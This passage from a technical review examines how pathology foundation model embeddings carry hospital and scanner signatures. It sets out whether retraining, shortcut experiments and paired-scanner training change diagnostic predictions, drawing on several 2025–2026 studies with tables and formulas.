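The team kept each encoder's original weights fixed and trained small added matrices, equal to less than 5% of its parameters. The versions they kept had trained for only 100 to 200 steps, or 180,000 to 360,000 tile images. The RI rose for all seven encoders, by 0.048 to 0.366. The team also tested the encoders on the 41 PLISM combinations left out of training, each with a new scanner, a new stain or both. When two scans differed only in scanner, the encoders found the matching tile among 256 candidates more than 99% of the time, compared with 75–98% before this training. When the scans differed only in stain, they did so 88–93% of the time,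 compared with 56–83% before. The test reused tissue locations from training, so it shows generalisation to new scanning and staining conditions but not to new tissue.

The team also chose which version to keep by its RI, so the RI gains are somewhat optimistic. Results on tests not used for that choice are mostly good, with average gene prediction and slide classification improving for every encoder. But calibration got worse for four of the seven encoders, and accuracy on TCGA-uniform, a collection of TCGA tiles, fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by five points on average. Each TCGA site code belongs to one combination of hospital and cancer type, so an encoder could do worse there because it has lost site information that helped it predict cancer type. It could also have lost useful biology. Matching tiles with different stains come from neighbouring sections with slightly different cells,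 so the objective may teach an encoder to ignore some real differences. The experiments do not distinguish these two explanations.

Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026) describe a related approach that needs no matched scans in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*. They trained a small adapter with strong artificial changes to the images. They found fewer signs of dataset-specific information, and claim only that the features "may" be more robust.

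### What scale still contributes

The retraining results are the strongest evidence that the training objective is responsible for strong site signatures. If small corpora were the cause, retraining on a few hundred thousand tiles from one set of slides should not have changed the RI so much. Retraining also removed most of the advantage of a large corpus. Midnight-12k was pretrained on 12,000 slides and Virchow2 on about 260 times as many, but after retraining they score about the same in both studies.

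Network size still seems to matter. In the Waiv study, all six encoders with more than 600 million parameters finished above all four smaller ones. The smaller ones include Waiv's own AquaViT (0.875), which has the same class of network as H0-mini. In the SPECTRA study, Phikon-v2, the only encoder below 600 million parameters, finished last. The larger encoders tend to have other advantages here too, but given Midnight-12k's result, slide count is not the obvious one.

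Evidence that a better training objective can outweigh site signatures is also stronger than evidence that it can remove them. The two retraining studies rely mainly on distances between embeddings, and neither reports a linear probe for site in its main results. GLMP is the only method here with site-probe results near chance, and it achieves this by discarding the image.

All of these experiments depended on a model that had already been trained. Distillation needs a trained teacher, CONCH v1.5 began as UNI, and retraining needs an encoder that already has useful tissue features. Phikon and Phikon-v2 show how much the starting point can matter. Their average RIs were almost identical before Waiv retrained them, at 0.476 and 0.469, but afterwards Phikon reached 0.630 and Phikon-v2 reached 0.806. Phikon-v2's larger corpus and network and its newer training method had not made it more robust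 by themselves, but they may have supplied tissue features that became useful once the objective no longer rewarded encoding the site.

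## Whether the remaining site information changes predictions

Linear probes can still predict the hospital or scanner from the embeddings of nearly every encoder, including those with good robustness scores. For a patient, this matters only if the diagnostic model built on those embeddings gives a different answer because of the hospital. A site probe cannot show whether this happens, because the probe and the diagnostic model learn separate weights.

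### How a model can receive site information without using it

The simplest diagnostic model is a linear probe trained on diagnoses. Let z be a slide's embedding as it would look at the hospital that supplied the training slides, and let δ be the change that another hospital's stain and scanner make to it. With weights w and a constant b, the model's scores for the same tissue are:

- training hospital: w·z + b
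- other hospital: w·z + w·δ + b

The scores at the two hospitals differ by w·δ. If the weights w make this product zero, the prediction is the same at both hospitals, even though a site probe can easily detect δ.

Training pushes w·δ away from zero when the site predicts the diagnosis, because using δ as a shortcut lowers the training error. But predictions can also depend on the hospital without a shortcut. If every training slide comes from one hospital, weights that respond to δ don't raise the training error, so the model's scores may shift when slides come from elsewhere.

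A new scanner can shift a model's predictions without changing the AUROC. If the model's score is the log-odds of disease and the scanner adds 1 to it for every slide, a patient whose predicted probability was 0.30 now gets 0.54, which crosses the usual threshold of 0.5. The order of the patients has not changed, so the AUROC on that scanner's slides stays the same, but the calibration has changed.

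### Strengthening the link between site and diagnosis

PathoROB's shortcut experiment increases the association between class and site in the training set, measured by Cramér's V, in steps from 0 to 1. Grisi and colleagues ran this protocol on 20 encoders. At each step they trained logistic regression probes on 20 resampled training sets and averaged the accuracy.

Because the test tiles are balanced, a probe that relies only on recognising the hospital scores at chance, which is 50% in a two-class task. The 2024 experiment on CAMELYON16 reversed the link between hospital and class in its test set, so accuracy there could fall far below chance.

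With a(V) for the accuracy at a given V and π for chance accuracy, the measure of loss is:

g(V) = (a(V) − a(0)) ÷ (a(0) − π)

nIPD = ∫₀¹ g(V) dV

In a two-class task, π is 0.5. A fall from 0.60 at V = 0 to 0.50 at V = 1 therefore gives g(1) = −1, and a fall from 0.95 to 0.792 gives g(1) = −0.158 ÷ 0.45 = −0.35.

The nIPD also depends on how early accuracy falls as V rises. If the probe that starts at 0.95 still scores 0.94 at V = 0.5, g is −0.02 there and the area under the curve is about −0.10. If its accuracy falls in a straight line instead, the area is about −0.18. The earlier loss is more worrying because hospitals in real training sets rarely predict the diagnosis perfectly.

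The table gives the rank correlation between each encoder's robustness score and its nIPD, for test tiles from the training sites and from unseen sites. A positive value means more robust encoders lost less performance.

| Dataset | CRoMa, training sites | RI, training sites | CRoMa, unseen sites | RI, unseen sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TCGA 4×4 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
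| Tolkach ESCA | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

At the training sites, the geometry of the frozen embeddings is strongly linked to the behaviour of a model trained on them. On Camelyon and TCGA 4×4, though, the team calculated CRoMa on the same tiles they used in the shortcut experiment, so the score might predict less well for a hospital whose slides it did not cover. The Tolkach ESCA result is somewhat reassuring, since the two sets of tiles differ there and the correlation is just as high.

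The link weakens at unseen sites, most of all on Camelyon, which has only 2,002 unseen tiles. Accuracy at a new hospital depends on both the shortcut the probe learned and how well it handles an unfamiliar stain, and CRoMa measures the second less directly. The RI predicts the losses about as well as CRoMa does.

The four slide-level encoders show most clearly that the site information a probe can read from an encoder differs from the site information that predictions use. A k-NN probe identified the centre of a prostate biopsy almost perfectly from all four, yet their nIPD at the training centres was −6.5% for MOOZY, −7.8% for PRISM, −18.9% for TITAN and −24.5% for Prov-GigaPath. MOOZY lost slightly less than PRISM despite a much lower median CRoMa (−0.02 against 0.26), so median CRoMa ranks the encoders by loss only approximately.

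The Prov-GigaPath results also show why the formula has to include chance accuracy. On biopsies from an outside collection, the model's probe scored only 0.548 when centre and diagnosis were not linked. The plain percentage drop was just 1.2%, but the nIPD, which accounts for chance accuracy, was −10.7%.

### From shortcut to wrong diagnosis

BIFOLD reports that a model in the PathoROB study had learned to link one hospital with healthy tissue, and that it confidently labelled a clearly malignant tile from that hospital as normal. This is one striking example that the institute chose to publicise, so it shows that the error can happen but not how often.

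Kömen and colleagues also found that encoders with a low RI tended to generalise worse and produced potentially dangerous failures in diagnosis, in searches for similar cases and in the automatic grouping of images. They tried repairs that leave the encoder unchanged, including stain normalisation and batch correction, which adjusts the embeddings so that those from different hospitals overlap. These repairs reduced the errors considerably but did not eliminate them.

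Ordinary training data can create the same link. *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning* (2026) examines three convolutional networks trained on TCGA slides to distinguish two kinds of lung cancer, adenocarcinoma and squamous-cell carcinoma. When the training slides from a centre showed only one of these cancers, the networks made almost no errors on that cancer at that centre, but they misclassified the other cancer there more often than before.

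The rise in errors suggests that the networks learned more than tissue features from the extra slides, since tissue features alone should not have made the other cancer so much harder to recognise at that one centre. The networks were trained directly on labelled images, without a frozen encoder, so the result supports the mechanism but does not show how large the effect is in current models.

### A weak slide signature without better accuracy

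*PANDA-PLUS-Bench* appears to be evidence against site information being the main obstacle to generalisation, because encoders with weaker signatures do not always do better on unfamiliar slides. The benchmark uses nine prostate biopsies from nine patients, and a k-NN classifier predicts each tile's Gleason pattern, a grade of prostate cancer based on gland shape. In the same-slide test, the classifier learns from 80% of a slide's tiles and predicts the rest. In the new-slide test, it learns from eight slides and predicts the ninth. The benchmark also measures how accurately a classifier identifies the slide from a tile's embedding, where chance accuracy is 0.111.

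| Encoder | Pretraining data | Names the slide | Gleason, same slide | Gleason, new slide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow | 1.5M slides | 0.807 | 0.715 | 0.508 |
| Virchow2 | 3.1M slides | 0.810 | 0.718 | 0.472 |
| UNI | 100k slides | 0.846 | 0.767 | 0.519 |
| UNI2 | over 350k slides | 0.850 | 0.715 | 0.476 |
| Phikon | 6k slides | 0.846 | 0.746 | 0.477 |
| Phikon-v2 | 58k slides | 0.850 | 0.722 | 0.472 |
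| HistoEncoder | 48M prostate tiles | 0.903 | 0.796 | 0.597 |

Virchow2 had one of the weakest slide signatures among the large encoders, yet it tied with Phikon-v2 for the lowest accuracy on new slides. HistoEncoder, a small encoder trained only on prostate tissue, had the strongest slide signature and the highest accuracy. Virchow was also more accurate on new slides than its successor, Virchow2, which was trained on twice as many slides.

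However, the benchmark is a poor test of whether site information changes predictions, because all nine slides come from one hospital, Radboud. The slides can still differ in how the laboratory handled them and in the patients they came from.

The six general encoders scored 0.47 to 0.52 on new slides, which is also close to what a classifier could get without looking at the tissue. About half of all the tiles show Gleason pattern 4, and a classifier that always answered "pattern 4" would average about 0.46 over the nine slides, based on each slide's tile counts. The ranking of these six encoders therefore means little, but HistoEncoder's lead is large enough to take more seriously.

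A weak site signature does not make an encoder accurate. Distinguishing neighbouring Gleason patterns requires fine detail about glands, and an encoder that lacks this detail will do badly on a new slide even if it captures little about where the slide came from.

### The same slide on different scanners

Scanning the same slide on different scanners isolates the scanner's effect, because the tissue and the stain stay the same. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) scanned 384 breast cancer slides from a Stockholm hospital on five scanners, two of them the same model. They tested 13 pathology encoders, from the early CTransPath to Virchow2, and a ResNet-50 trained on photographs.

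For each encoder, the researchers trained diagnostic models on TCGA breast slides for five tasks: predicting the status of three routine biomarkers (the oestrogen receptor, the progesterone receptor and HER2), distinguishing low from high tumour grade, and distinguishing all three grades. They trained each model ten times on different data splits and applied it to all five scans of each Stockholm slide.

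AUROC stayed largely the same across scanners, but calibration shifted. A hospital that chose its decision threshold on one scanner could therefore classify patients differently after buying another, even if the AUROC barely changed. In most encoders, the scanner also clearly changed both the overall distances between patients' embeddings and which patients were closest together.

No encoder was reliably robust, and robustness did not simply increase with scale or in newer encoders. The vision-language encoders seemed to have an advantage, which the team links to their more diverse training data, although the captions are an equally plausible cause. Those encoders were not among the best at the five prediction tasks.

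In *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026) measured how much predictions disagree. Their paper is the first version of the one whose linear probe recognised scanners almost perfectly. They used eight encoders and 27,042 scans from 6,155 patients with bowel cancer. They trained models to predict whether a patient would have a good or poor outcome after surgery, then tested them on 2,875 patients from a clinical trial. A UK laboratory processed one section of each tumour, and another was scanned on five scanners in Norway.

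The inconsistency score is a relative standard deviation of the predictions for one patient's scans, so 0 means identical predictions. Agreement is the share of scan pairs whose predictions put the patient in the same outcome group. The table compares these two measures with the scanner probe and with the median CRoMa on Camelyon for five of the encoders.

| Encoder | Pretraining slides | Scanner probe accuracy | Median CRoMa, Camelyon | Inconsistency | Agreement |
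|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hibou-L | over 1M | 0.986 | −0.44 | 0.52 | about 80% |
| Phikon-v2 | 58k | 1.000 | −0.21 | 0.45 | about 86% |
| UNI | 100k | above 0.998 | −0.03 | about 0.25 | 90–93% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 171k | 0.992 | 0.01 | about 0.25 | 90–93% |
| Virchow2 | 3.1M | above 0.998 | 0.20 | about 0.25 | 90–93% |

Probes identified the scanner least accurately from Hibou-L, yet its predictions were the least consistent. Scanner probe accuracy therefore does not show how much a diagnostic model depends on the scanner. CRoMa is a better guide, since the two encoders with the lowest median CRoMa also gave the least consistent predictions, but it does not distinguish the other three. Corpus size does not distinguish them either. Virchow2 was trained on about 30 times as many slides as UNI, and their predictions were about equally consistent.

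The UK and Norwegian sections are different slices of the same tumour, so some of the disagreement may reflect real differences in tissue. Consistency also depended on the task. When the team predicted whether early bowel cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, Hibou-L was about as consistent as the best encoders, and UNI did poorly. So an encoder's robustness on one diagnostic question is weak evidence of its robustness on another.

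### Slides from laboratories outside the training set

Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested how models trained at one hospital perform on slides from many others. They trained the models on 835 slides from the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital near London to distinguish 14 soft-tissue tumours and lookalikes. They then tested them on 280 more slides from the same laboratory and on 813 slides stained at 74 institutions, all scanned on the same brand of scanner. The table gives the average accuracy over the 14 diagnoses.

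| Model | Same laboratory | 74 institutions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2 | 0.939 | 0.842 | 0.097 |
| TITAN | 0.932 | 0.869 | 0.063 |
| Virchow | 0.921 | 0.859 | 0.062 |
| CONCH v1.5 | 0.911 | 0.737 | 0.174 |
| Path Foundation | 0.911 | 0.736 | 0.175 |
| PRISM | 0.882 | 0.811 | 0.071 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.821 | 0.466 | 0.355 |

Every model lost accuracy, and the convolutional network lost by far the most. The training slides all came from one laboratory, so the models could not have used the site as a shortcut. A better explanation is that they had never been exposed to another laboratory's stain. Some of the loss may be unrelated to staining, since cases that other hospitals refer to a specialist centre could be harder to diagnose.

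CONCH v1.5 lost far more accuracy here than UNI2-h, even though its median CRoMa, a distance-based score, is 0.19 on Camelyon, among the highest, and UNI2-h's is only 0.04. Similar tissue from two hospitals can lie fairly close together in an embedding while a diagnostic model trained at one hospital still misjudges slides from the other.

The team added 121 slides from outside laboratories to the training set and retrained the diagnostic models. Accuracy on the 813 slides then improved significantly for Path Foundation, UNI2, CONCH v1.5 and ResNet-50, but not for Virchow, TITAN and PRISM, perhaps because they had lost less to begin with. The more varied training data partly compensated for the shortcomings of the weaker encoders.

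Chai and colleagues also ran a controlled staining experiment. They cut 30 thin sections from one tumour of each type, sent them to 30 hospital laboratories for staining, and scanned the returned slides on three scanners. On a two-dimensional map, UNI2's embeddings grouped by scanner within each diagnosis, while TITAN's barely did. Neither model's embeddings grouped by staining laboratory. But each diagnosis came from a single patient, so the clear grouping by diagnosis on these maps could partly reflect differences between patients.

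Akebli and Della Mea (2026), in *Domain Generalization of Histopathology Foundation Models in Multicenter, Multi-Scanner Cohorts*, tested ten frozen encoders on two tasks of very different difficulty. They compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes slides from all sources, with tests on a centre or scanner excluded from training.

The easy task was to tell bowel slides with a tumour from benign ones. Ordinary cross-validation gave AUROCs of 0.990 to 0.999, and holding out a centre or a scanner changed them by at most one percentage point. Any remaining site information hardly mattered when the tumour was so easy to recognise.

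The harder task was to sort tiles of breast tissue into invasive cancer, non-invasive epithelium, dead tissue and everything else. Depending on the encoder, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 8.8 points at unseen centres and by 5.6 to 10.9 points on unseen scanners. The AUROC fell by less than four points. Most of the decline was in telling non-invasive from invasive tissue, a distinction that affects staging and treatment. The table shows how often the classifier misclassified non-invasive tiles as invasive, for the strongest and weakest encoders.

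| Test | Virchow2 | Phikon-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sources mixed | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| Unseen centre | 8.2% | 24.4% |
| Unseen scanner | 14.1% | 30.4% |

With mixed sources, Phikon-v2 and Virchow2 look almost equally safe. On an unseen scanner, Phikon-v2's rate is eight times as high and Virchow2's is five times as high, so most of the risk for both did not show up in ordinary cross-validation.

Akebli and Della Mea conclude that a new scanner is harder than a new centre, but their F1-scores, which combine precision and sensitivity for each tissue class, probably exaggerate the difference. One of the seven scanners had no invasive tiles. If the calculation counted that class as zero on that scanner, the average for invasive tissue, otherwise 0.85, would drop by a seventh, or about 12 points. They report an extra loss of 10 to 14 points for invasive tissue on unseen scanners. Accuracy, which does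 not have this problem, also fell further on unseen scanners than at unseen centres, but by a smaller margin.

The two studies give mixed evidence on whether scale makes encoders more robust. Virchow2, which had the largest corpus of the ten encoders, was the most robust overall on the breast task, and UNI2-h was nearly as robust. But Hibou-L, which was trained on more than a million slides, was among the worst, and Akebli and Della Mea found no clear correlation between robustness and the number of parameters. Some of the breast slides came from TCGA, so they may have been in the training data of encoders trained on TCGA.

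### Training the diagnostic model to ignore the scanner

If a diagnostic model's weights determine whether site information affects its predictions, training those weights differently should help even when the encoder stays the same. In *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025) added a training objective, ScanGen, that makes a diagnostic model's internal features more similar for the same tissue on different scanners. They tested it on predicting EGFR mutations from lung cancer slides. Henriksen and colleagues report that robustness improved by 21% with two scans of each section and by 34% with six.

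Henriksen and colleagues also penalized differences between scanners in the final prediction. They scanned each training slide on two scanners, aligned the images, and added two terms to the usual objective. One pulls together the features of the same patch of tissue on both scanners and pushes apart those of different patients. The other is the squared difference between the model's predictions for the two scans. Without this second term, they argue, later layers of the model could amplify any small scanner difference that remains in the features.

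For predicting outcome, inconsistency fell below 0.2 for all eight encoders. For six of them, it fell below 0.1 and agreement between scans rose above 95%. The improvement also held for scanners that the team had not used in training. Accuracy stayed the same or rose.

Accuracy gains were clearer for the lymph-node task. Only Hibou-L had an average AUROC above 0.7 without the extra terms, but all eight models did with them. Virchow2's AUROC rose from 0.64 to 0.73, and agreement between scans rose from 83% to 97%.

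The encoders were frozen throughout, so the scanner was as easy to identify from their embeddings as before, and only the diagnostic models' use of that information changed. The rise in accuracy suggests that relying on the scanner had lowered these models' accuracy, although the extra terms may also have helped by reducing overfitting more generally. Models trained without the terms often gave extreme scores, sometimes in opposite directions for two scans of the same patient, and adding the terms made the scores more moderate.

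The method needs expensive paired scans, and the weight on its extra terms needs careful tuning. The best weight ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the encoder and task, and too high a weight reduced accuracy. Both tasks concern bowel cancer.

In the outcome experiment, the least consistent encoder trained with the extra terms gave more consistent predictions than the most consistent encoder trained without them. A hospital that wants stable predictions might therefore gain more from changing how it trains its diagnostic model than from switching to a larger encoder. The encoder still mattered, because Hibou-L and Phikon-v2 remained the least consistent of the eight after the same training.
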